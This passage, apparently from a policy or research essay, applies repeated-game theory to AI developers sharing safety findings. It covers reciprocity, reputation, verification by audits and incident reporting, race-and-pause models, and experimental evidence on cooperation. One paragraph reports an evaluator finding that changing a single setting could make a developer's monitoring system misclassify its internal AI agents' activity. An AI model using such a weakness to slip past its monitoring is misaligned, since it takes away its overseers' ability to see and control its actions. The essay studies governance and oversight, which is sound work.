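Repetition therefore brings back the assurance problem. Suppose each developer must choose between tit for tat and always withholding. At a weight of 0.8, two developers that choose tit for tat get 10 each. If one chooses tit for tat and the other always withholds, the first gets −1 and the second gets 3. Two withholders get 0 each. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. A should choose tit for tat if it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that B will, so quite weak evidence is enough to justify starting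 to share. At a weight of 0.5, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

### A known last round

If A and B know that they will play exactly five rounds, the threat fails. Nothing follows the fifth round, so both withhold in it. In the fourth, each knows that the other will withhold in the fifth whatever happens now, so sharing would gain neither of them anything later, and both withhold again. The same reasoning applies to the third round, the second and the first, so the two never share. Game theorists call this backward induction.

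A game with a 20% chance of ending after each round lasts five rounds on average, but the developers never know which round will be the last. Their weight on the next round is 0.8 if they don't discount time, and sharing can be an equilibrium from the start. Whether they can count back from a known last round matters more than how long the game lasts.

Cooperation may break down even if both players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. They would withhold in the last possible round, so they would also withhold in the round before it, and so on back to the present. Since no company lasts for ever, this reasoning seems to rule out any lasting cooperation, but it rests on strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must also remain certain even after a long run of sharing that, by this reasoning,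 rational players would never have begun.

Small doubts are enough to break this chain of reasoning. Suppose ten rounds remain and A thinks that B either plays tit for tat or always withholds. A can share until B withholds, and withhold its own finding in the last round. This does better than always withholding if the chance that B plays tit for tat is more than one in nineteen. A calculating B that knew this would have a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player in the early rounds, which would make sharing even more attractive to A. Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, proved that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even in long games of known length, people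 behave much as they do when the length is indefinite, except in the last few rounds.

### Selection in the repeated game

Sober (1992), in *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, asked when self-interest favours cooperation, both in what people choose by deliberation and in what natural selection produces. Repetition helps selection favour cooperation even when partners meet at random, because it creates assortment among their acts, meaning that cooperation tends to be met with cooperation.

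Suppose half the developers in a large population play tit for tat, half always withhold, and each pair plays five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players share in every round, but a tit-for-tat player that meets a withholder shares once and then stops. A developer's partner therefore shares in 83% of the rounds in which the developer shares and 7% of the rounds in which it withholds. Tit-for-tat players earn 4.5 on average and withholders earn 1.5. With an average of five rounds, tit for tat spreads whenever it makes up more than an eighth of the population.

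A fixed last round undermines cooperation less here than it does among players who reason, because selection can work only on strategies that already exist. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat players earn 20 with each other, while a constant withholder earns 3 from them and cannot spread when it is rare. But a variant that plays tit for tat until the last round and then withholds earns 21 against a tit-for-tat player, so it spreads if it appears. A variant that withholds in the last two rounds can then displace it in the same way. *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1992) reports simulations of this kind of game in which cooperation could flourish for long periods before it eventually died out.

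Axelrod had argued that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when the game has no fixed end. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy that leaves nothing to chance (a "pure" strategy) is stable, including tit for tat. This is because strategies that differ only in how they would respond to withholding behave identically while everyone shares, so selection does not favor one over another.

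A few newcomers can then open a tit-for-tat population to exploitation. Suppose some use a more patient version that retaliates only after two lapses in a row, and others use a suspicious version that withholds first and then copies its partner. At a weight of 0.8, ordinary tit for tat earns about 3.9 against the suspicious version, because the two take turns retaliating. The patient version earns 7, because it overlooks the first lapse. It earns 10 against everyone else, as ordinary tit for tat does, so it gradually spreads. Once it is common, a developer can exploit it by withholding in every second round.

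Two weaker kinds of stability are still possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak, who asked how large an invasion a strategy can withstand before it risks dying out. No strategy can resist every invading group as large as itself. But as the weight approaches 1, strategies that never withhold first and always retaliate immediately come close to that limit. Any strategy that comes as close must share almost all the time.

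The second kind depends on mistakes. If players always have some chance of making the wrong choice, every possible sequence of choices eventually occurs, and strategies that differ only in their response to withholding begin to behave differently. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Both a modified tit for tat and always withholding meet this condition. The industry could therefore settle into more than one stable pattern under selection, as it could under deliberation.

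### A race that may end decisively

AI developers may not expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. Some people think one developer will gain a lead that no rival can close, after which it would need nothing from the others.

Ordinary sharing can remain stable even when the race is fairly likely to end soon, because the weight on the next exchange only has to stay above one third. If developers exchange findings every quarter and discount the next quarter by 5%, the weight stays above that threshold until the chance that the race ends before the next exchange exceeds about 65%. Above that chance, a developer does better to withhold even an ordinary finding.

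Exceptional findings are a more serious threat. At a weight of 0.8, all future sharing is worth 8 to a developer, so it will withhold any finding that is worth more than 8 to keep to itself. Suppose A discovers a training method that makes models both safer and much more useful, and sharing it would lower A's payoff by 10. A withholds it, and if B responds by withholding permanently, the two also stop exchanging routine reports that were still worth sharing. The possibility of such a discovery weakens cooperation even before one occurs. If each round carries a 5% chance that one of them makes such a discovery, the weight falls to 0.76 and future sharing is worth only about 6.3, leaving aside what the discoverer gains.

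As a decisive end to the race approaches, both sides of this comparison shift against sharing. If the chance that the race ends within the quarter rises from 16% to 40%, the value of future sharing falls from about 8 to about 2.7. Meanwhile, a finding that could help its owner win becomes more valuable, and remedies that also improve the product are the most likely to provide that help.

Sharing could also collapse long before the weight is low. If both developers could work out the round from which the weight would stay below one third, they would expect withholding from then on, and by backward induction they would withhold now too. Their best protection is that neither knows when that round will come. But the leading developer would probably find out first, because it knows what its unreleased models can do. A laggard that suspects this has reason to read the leader's silence as a sign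 that the round is near.

Smaller and more frequent exchanges reduce ordinary temptations to withhold. If A and B split each quarter's sharing into three monthly exchanges, a developer gains only a third as much by withholding in any one, while the future cooperation it puts at risk is still worth between 8 and 9. This doesn't help with a single finding worth 10, which can't be split into harmless pieces. For such findings, developers might do better to agree in advance that each may keep them, so that B does not treat A's silence as a breach. But A could then describe almost any finding as exceptional.

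### Reputation among third parties

So far only B has punished A for withholding information from B. If A next deals with C, and C knows how A treated B, C can also reward or punish A. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

Suppose developers meet a new partner each round, and each shares unless it knows that its partner has withheld before. Let k be the chance that a partner knows a developer's record. A developer that shares gets 2 a round. One that regularly withholds avoids the cost of sharing and gets 3 from partners who don't know its record, so it averages 3(1 − k). Sharing does better if k is more than one third. In general, k has to exceed the cost of sharing divided by the benefit, a rule from the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak.

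News spreads easily among half a dozen companies whose staff move between them, so once somebody notices the withholding, k could well exceed one third. The penalty can also be large. In the earlier example with six members, each gets 14 a round when all share, and a lone withholder gets 15. If the other five then excluded it for good, it would gain 1 now and lose 14 in every later round, so a continuation weight above one fifteenth would deter it.

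Reputation can sustain sharing where it is already common, but it doesn't get sharing started. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied players who meet at random and see a little of their partner's past behaviour. They showed that defection is evolutionarily stable however much the players can observe.

A known end undermines reputation too. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates this with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of markets. The store would like a reputation for fighting newcomers, but everyone knows it won't fight in the last market, where it has no later newcomer to scare off. Fighting in the second-to-last market would therefore deter no one, so the store won't fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

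Records can also be too crude. A record that shows what a developer did, but not to whom or why, discourages developers from refusing to share with withholders, even though such refusals are supposed to deter withholding. Suppose A refuses to share with B, a known withholder, and so saves 1. If C sees only that A withheld, C may withhold from A, and A then loses 3. Counting the next round in full, A does better by refusing B only if k is less than one third, but Nowak's rule requires k to be more than one third.

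### Choosing partners

When developers interact repeatedly, they can remember who shared with them, and this memory can produce assortment without any visible mark of who cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Skyrms in which players start with random partners and then return more often to those with whom they did well. Eventually, both cooperators and defectors seek out cooperators.

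Sharers don't necessarily do better than withholders just because other developers seek them out. Suppose half the developers in the running example share, and every developer approaches one sharer each round. A sharer gets 2 from the sharer it approaches, 2 from a sharer that approaches it, and −1 from a withholder that approaches it, for a total of 3. A withholder also gets 3, all from the sharer it approaches, since nobody approaches it. If sharers are a minority, they do worse than withholders. If sharers can turn withholders away, they get 4 and withholders get nothing.

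When developers can leave a bad partner, they have a reason to behave well and to advertise it. The economist Gordon Tullock made this point in 1985, according to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. In a large market, a company that cheats one partner can often find another that hasn't heard about it. This is harder with only half a dozen frontier developers. But replacements are also scarce, so a developer may put up with it when its most useful partner withholds information.

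### Misjudged motives and signals of good intent

A developer that fails to share may have had nothing to share, or its lawyers may have held the report back over antitrust law, but its rival can't tell either case from deliberate withholding. Under tit for tat, one such misunderstanding sets off a series of retaliations. If accidental lapses keep occurring, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players' average payoff per round moves towards the average of the four possible payoffs. In the running example that is 1, half of what steady sharing would bring.

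The usual remedy is to forgive some lapses. If B continues to share after a fraction g of A's lapses, then A gains 1 now by withholding and loses 3w(1 − g) in the next round. At a weight of w = 0.8, B can forgive up to 58% of lapses without giving A a reason to withhold on purpose.

If B forgives at random, it ignores whatever it knows about A's reasons. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, modelled players who try to infer motives. Each adds its partner's payoff to its own, weighted by the probability it assigns to the partner being the same kind of player. When such a player can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, as in the running example, it does so if that probability is above one third. The probability starts at one half, so the player begins by giving. If the partner then refuses to give, unprovoked, the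 player concludes that the partner is probably selfish. If the player had refused first, the partner's refusal could be selfishness or fair retaliation, so the player's opinion changes less. In simulated evolution, these players outcompeted tit for tat and other simple rules over a wider range of conditions.

Developers could make such inferences easier by telling their rivals when they are holding something back, and why. But a company that meant to exploit its rivals could give the same reasons. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because a statement carries information only if companies that make it behave differently from those that don't. Rosenstock's examples of possible signals include agreeing to an independent audit.

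A signal that requires a sacrifice can separate developers that care about the future from those that don't. Suppose a developer must give up some payoff before its first exchange with a tit-for-tat player. A developer that gives the future a weight of 0.8 expects 10 from lasting cooperation. One with a weight of 0.2 would get only 2.5 from cooperating, so it prefers to withhold immediately and take 3. Any sacrifice between 3 and 10 attracts the first and keeps out the second. This sacrifice could be an audit, a delayed launch or a valuable finding handed over first. Rosenstock warns that such signals may be incompatible with competitive success, and a developer that falls behind because of them will not be a useful partner for long.

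### Rival steel firms that traded know-how

Competitors in other industries have shared valuable knowledge without a contract. The best-known case comes from American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap instead of smelting ore. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the economist Eric von Hippel reported interviews with managers at the four largest producers and six others chosen at random. Managers at all ten said that their firms routinely traded know-how about their production processes, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a rival's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel also included an eleventh firm, Quanex, which did not trade, because other managers had named it as an exception.

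Engineers did most of the trading. An engineer stuck on a problem would phone an acquaintance at another firm, who helped if the information was useful but not vital and the caller seemed likely to help in return. Nobody kept count of favours, but people felt strongly that they should return them. A manager at the minimill firm Chaparral said of plant visits: "If they don't let us in [to their plant] we won't let them in".

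Von Hippel explained this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A piece of know-how has a basic value that its owner keeps after sharing it, plus an extra value that lasts only while the rival lacks it. If the basic value is 3 and the extra value is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 4 and 3. Each is 4 more than in the running example, so the firms face the same choice. The threshold for the continuation weight is the extra value divided by the basic value, which is again one third. If the extra value exceeds the basic value, the game is a deadlock and the firms do better not to trade.

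Aerospace engineers described behaviour that fits the model. They normally exchanged know-how freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed once it had been awarded. Exclusive knowledge was worth more in those few months because rivals had no time to work out the same thing themselves. Sharing survived these interruptions, which suggests that a temporary halt need not end it if everybody understands the reason. But the engineers knew there would be another contract, whereas a decisive lead in AI might leave nothing further to compete for.

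The evidence is only suggestive. Von Hippel could not check what managers said about their own trading, though he trusted it because people at different firms independently gave similar accounts. He did not measure how firms punished those that took information without sharing any. The practice also varied between industries. It seemed widespread among aerospace firms and rare among makers of powdered metals, and Quanex said that secrecy was normal among specialty steel producers.

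Most of the know-how that firms traded was the kind a competent engineer could have worked out given time. Many jailbreaks and test methods are probably like this, so keeping them secret gives little lasting advantage. A remedy that makes a product much better is more like a method that one minimill kept to itself for several years. The method let it roll a shape that no other minimill could, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. When its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, its sales department was furious. Von Hippel also mentioned knowledge of safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry, where sharing widely among rivals may itself have competitive value.

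Steel engineers usually traded advice in response to a request, so the engineer who asked knew when the other refused, and could test any advice by trying it. AI developers often lack these checks when they share safety information. A developer can't request a warning about a danger it has never thought of, and if a rival keeps quiet about that danger, the developer may never learn that there was anything to share.

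## Verification: how quickly and how surely withholding is noticed

B's threat to stop sharing deters A only if B finds out when A withholds something. The thresholds so far mostly rest on the assumption that B always finds out before the next round. Verification means any way for one developer, or a third party, to check whether another has done what it said. Real checks are slow, miss some withholding, and sometimes flag developers that withheld nothing.

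### How slow or unreliable a check can be

Suppose the continuation weight is 0.8 and B takes L rounds to discover that A has started to withhold, after which B never shares again. A gets 3 in each of those L rounds and 0 afterwards, so withholding has a present value of 3(1 − 0.8^L)/(1 − 0.8). Steady sharing is worth 10, as before, so it is at least as good as withholding when 0.8^L ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before B notices | Value of withholding to A |
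|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 10.1 |

B can therefore notice withholding up to four rounds late, which is a year if the developers exchange findings every quarter. The limit is ten rounds at a weight of 0.9 but only one at 0.5, so a slow check may stop working as a decisive end to the race approaches. Splitting quarterly exchanges into monthly ones extends the longest tolerable delay only from 12 months to 14.

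Now suppose that B notices each act of withholding immediately with probability q, and otherwise never notices it. By withholding once, A gains 1 but risks losing all future sharing, which is worth 8. This risk deters A if 8q is at least 1, so a 12.5% chance of detection is enough. If A gained 4 by withholding a finding, deterrence would require a 50% chance.

If withholding has a 12.5% chance of being detected each round, a developer that withholds every time goes undetected for eight rounds on average. That chance is enough to deter it, but a check that always took five rounds to catch it would not be. Because the developer discounts later rounds, it loses much more from being caught early than it gains from being caught late. Random inspections can therefore deter more than scheduled ones with the same average delay.

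### False alarms

All this assumes that B never accuses A wrongly. Suppose that in each round in which A shares, there is a chance f that B mistakenly concludes that A withheld and stops sharing for good. For simplicity, A never doubts B's conduct. Sharing is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8(1 − f)) to A. Withholding once still gains A 1, but it now raises the chance of a breakdown to q from f rather than from zero. A shares if q is at least 0.125 + 1.5f.

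| Chance of a false alarm per round | Value of sharing to A | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 8.3 | 20% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 27.5% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 42.5% |

False alarms reduce what A has to lose, and A may also be punished even if it behaves well. A more sensitive check strengthens deterrence only if it raises the detection rate by more than 1.5 percentage points for every point it adds to the false-alarm rate.

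If the threat of punishment works and A always shares, every alarm is false, and B can work this out. B has to punish A anyway, because A would start to withhold once it learned that alarms had no consequences. False alarms do less damage when the punishment is shorter. If B detects half of all withholding and raises false alarms 5% of the time, suspending sharing for two rounds is enough to deter A, and sharing is then worth 9.3 to A instead of 8.3. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ambiguous findings among the broader challenges for verification, but describes them as possibly manageable.

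### Two firms and a shared disaster

Two recent models examine delayed detection when rivals face a common danger. They cover how fast or how far firms develop AI, but not whether firms share a finding.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur and end both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

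Firms can race, developing at full speed forever, or pace, advancing together in step with the safety threshold and running no risk. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it can slow down while the other catches up. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov equilibria, in which each firm's actions depend only on the current position, not on how the firms reached it.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it is under the actual rate, which may rise as the firms pull away from safety. In their worked case, the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the logarithm of its profits, and each unit of its rival's subtracts 1. Two firms that race instead of pacing each go faster by 0.5, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that races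 instead of pacing, while its rival races regardless, makes its own profits grow faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. These two numbers are the cutoffs:

- Below 0.5, disaster is too unlikely to outweigh the extra growth. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, much as in a deadlock.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

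At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, per unit of their initial profits. If one firm is slightly ahead, it gets 0.3448 by racing. If it instead slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing and about 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will pace too.

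Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less speed. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing would no longer be a Markov equilibrium with a constant hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, but developers might raise it by sharing safety findings.

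So far each firm has seen its rival's capabilities immediately. In an extension, a firm sees them only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys them. A firm that secretly begins to race can then build a lead during the lag. It keeps that lead afterwards because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it.

At intermediate risk, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. The formula for the longest such lag holds only when the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, so the table uses constant hazards and keeps the other numbers from the worked case. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every case.

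| Hazard | Racing, if noticed at once | Racing, if never noticed | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

A firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time (the units are arbitrary) would earn about two and a half times as much as its rival once it deployed its models. When the danger is greater, pacing can hold even with slower detection, because a firm that nobody catches may still not survive to enjoy its lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator inside each company could shorten the lag by tracking models before deployment. A shorter lag would make pacing possible in more cases but not certain, since racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

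The time available for a response may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from an unanswered breakout and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, because it lowers the expected payoff from breaking out to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2).

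As the window shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In the example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. Gan assumes that every reported violation is real, so false alarms would make these results worse.

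### Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers suggest a stag hunt, though neither speaker had to give anything up to say so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these answers and ask why coordination would be hard.

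In this model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay and is never wrong.

In one example, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if either firm is still developing. Stopping together is worth 10 times its current profits to each firm. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 times if the rival never finds out. If news of a stop arrived instantly, both firms would stop at once. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if news takes 15 units or more on average. With an average delay of 15 units, the rival has about a one in sixteen chance of learning of the stop before disaster strikes. Even that chance is nearly enough to justify stopping first, because stopping together is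 worth much more than racing.

Even if firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, they still have a reason to delay. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it could keep improving its product until it had proof that the other had stopped. If both wait for that proof, neither stops. The sooner firms can get proof, the less they gain from stopping second, so the expected delay is shorter.

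Trust complicates this. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. When news takes two units on average, the example gives three ranges:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never do.
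- Above about 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out, so two rational firms are less likely to race forever.

Faster news can prevent cooperation at some levels of trust. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three units of time on average, stopping together at the start is an equilibrium. If it takes only one, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither will stop without it, and both race forever. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

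Developers exchanging findings could face the same temptation. Each may want to withhold its own finding until it has received the other's and confirmed that it is genuine. An intermediary that released both findings at once would remove the advantage of going second.

### When there may have been nothing to share

In both models, concealment is eventually discovered, because the hidden AI system is deployed or news of a stop arrives. No similar event is bound to reveal a withheld safety finding, so if A tells B nothing this quarter, B can't tell whether A is hiding something or has found nothing.

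Suppose B initially sees a 50% chance that A withholds everything, and that an honest A would have something to share in half of all quarters. Each quarter in which A shares nothing then doubles the odds that A is withholding, so after four B can be 94% sure. But if an honest A would have something to share in only one quarter in ten, four silent quarters raise B's estimate only to about 60%, and reaching 94% takes nearly seven years. Withholding is therefore hardest to detect this way for the rarest findings, which may well be the most serious.

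A developer that wanted to deceive its rival could share its minor findings and withhold the important ones rather than stay silent. Its record would then look just like that of an honest developer that had found nothing important. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with the documents developers publish about their models, since developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively.

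*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states seeking a transformative form of AI, one of which is ahead. Research produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The leader can offer a bargain in which the laggard stops its own research and, each time the leader makes a discovery, receives an older one that the leader has already tested. This keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

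The bargain may require a gap of the right size. In one numerical case, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to bother sharing. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. Under a cash deal, the laggard would fall further behind until the leader could safely stop paying, and the laggard refuses the deal because it can foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

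Stafford and Trager then suppose that the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The original bargain no longer works, because the leader can always say that it has nothing new. They propose a fixed schedule instead, under which the leader hands over one discovery every so many periods, regardless of its recent luck. This can be an equilibrium, but the bargain occasionally collapses even though nobody cheated, because after a long enough run of bad luck the leader may have nothing that the laggard lacks.

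Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons, then added the promise of civilian technology after other states objected. Some of those states could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave them bargaining power. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, though alliances and security guarantees also help explain the gap.

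A schedule is less useful for safety information than for the discoveries in the model, which are interchangeable. If A owes B one finding a quarter, A can share a minor jailbreak and withhold a serious flaw. B receives something each quarter but still doesn't know what else A has.

### What different checks can reveal

No check can prove that A has withheld nothing, but by the earlier calculation, proof isn't necessary as long as A thinks there is a large enough chance that someone will notice. That chance depends on the kind of finding.

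| Check | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Missing or false results on agreed questions | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Outside auditors | Records and practices that contradict what the developer has disclosed | Whatever lies outside their access or expertise |
| Protected incident reporting | Events that staff know about and are willing to report | Events that nobody noticed or wants to report |
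| Technical checks | How much computing took place, and whether it matched a declared plan | What anyone learned from it |

**Shared tests** address the problem of silence by settling in advance what each developer will report. If A and B agree to run the same hundred tests on every new model and exchange the results, a missing result is obvious. A false result is harder to spot, but a third party with access to the model could rerun some of the tests. If A falsified one result, rerunning 13 tests chosen at random would give a 13% chance of including it, just above the 12.5% needed. A can still withhold anything it learned in other ways.

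**Outside auditors** can look for things the developer never agreed to report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving independent evaluators the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents that employees have. These evaluators could compare what a developer tells them with what they see, which would make omissions easier to notice. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company's monitoring system to misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

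Access can still be too narrow. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in, they could not query the model involved. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

An auditor could in principle tell B that A is withholding something serious without revealing what it is. Whether this would deter A depends on the audit contract. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the auditor publishes anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the report its rivals need, unless the withdrawal itself became public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Current practice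 falls well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting on outside audits is inconsistent, and that developers' own documents often give little detail about the auditors' methods.

Audits don't have to happen every round to deter withholding. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) assumes that an audit detects a violation 80% of the time. If that were true of withheld findings, auditing A at random in one round out of six would give about a 13% chance of detection in any given round. The 80% is an assumption, though, and a finding that a few researchers discussed in person would be much harder to detect than a large training run.

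**Protected incident reporting** lets developers or their staff report what went wrong without being penalised for what they reveal. It can work by lowering the cost of sharing, even if detection doesn't improve. In the running example, if protection from legal liability cut the cost of sharing from 1 to 0.5, the detection chance needed would fall from 12.5% to 5%.

Protecting employees who report withheld findings also raises the chance of detection. If 14 people know about a finding and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting that the company withheld it, there is about a 13% chance that at least one will. Serious incidents usually involve more people than minor ones, so this is one of the few checks that may work better for the findings that matter most. But colleagues who have the same manager or own stock in the company may all keep quiet for the same reason.

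A duty to report doesn't guarantee that the reports are complete. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a report's contents may be difficult to verify, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written reports leave a record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. The record helps most when the truth comes out in some other way, such as through an accident.

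**Technical checks** measure physical or digital traces of AI development, such as the number of chips in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal methods were not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres could often take their place. These methods are much better at verifying limits on development than promises to share safety information, because chips running in a data centre show that a developer is training or testing something, but not whether the developer has discovered a flaw.

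Pre-registration could narrow that gap. Young proposes that developers commit to the details of each large training run in advance, using cryptography to prevent later changes to the record. Developers could do the same with safety experiments. B would then know that A had run an experiment and could ask for the result, just as people ask about a registered medical trial with no published result. However, A could leave an experiment off the register, and many discoveries happen by accident.

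Combining checks helps only if they cover the same findings. Two independent checks that each have a 7% chance of exposing a withheld test result give a combined chance of 13.5%, which is enough to deter A. If one of them covers only test results and the other only incidents, A faces a 7% chance whichever it withholds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that a rational treaty violator chooses the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. With safety information, a developer is probably least likely to be caught withholding an unexpected discovery that only a few people know about and no agreed test would have found.

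## What people, simulated firms and language models do in race games

The threat of losing a rival's future findings deters a developer only if the developer works out what it could lose and acts on the answer. Since the 1970s, economists have tested whether people do this by paying volunteers to play a prisoner's dilemma in which a random draw after each round decides whether there is another. The chance of another round serves as the continuation weight.

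### How people respond to the future

In their review *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game at various payoffs and weights. One of their cases has the same payoffs as the running example, apart from scale.

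| | Weight of 0.105 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game played | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People who are new to the game barely respond to the weight. After 14 games they respond strongly, because they have learned to defect when the future is short and cooperate when it is long. AI developers are probably closer to the beginners in the first row, since they are playing one long game without rehearsals. But they can take advice, and some of their executives have dealt with rivals in other industries.

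The theory of repeated games correctly predicts that people cooperate more where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 14% of players began by cooperating where it could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did where it could. But players often failed to reach an available cooperative equilibrium. Hardly anyone cooperated in one experiment with a weight of 0.75, where a lone cooperator lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. Cooperation was common only where it was the better choice even for a player who thought the other rather unlikely to cooperate. In the running example, a weight of one third makes sharing possible, but people seem to need a weight well above one half before a large majority shares.

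Luck also affects cooperation. People whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, usually a different person. People were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate if their last game had run for 15 rounds instead of five. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore end up cooperating at different rates because of what happened in their first few games. In an industry with half a dozen firms, one early favour or breach could have a similar effect.

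People mostly use simple strategies. Always defecting, tit for tat and permanent retaliation together accounted for a majority of play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimates. Few people used win-stay, lose-shift, although it does well in simulations.

Some experiments found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a known, fixed length equal to the random games' average. Others found no difference overall.

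### Mistakes against a predictable opponent

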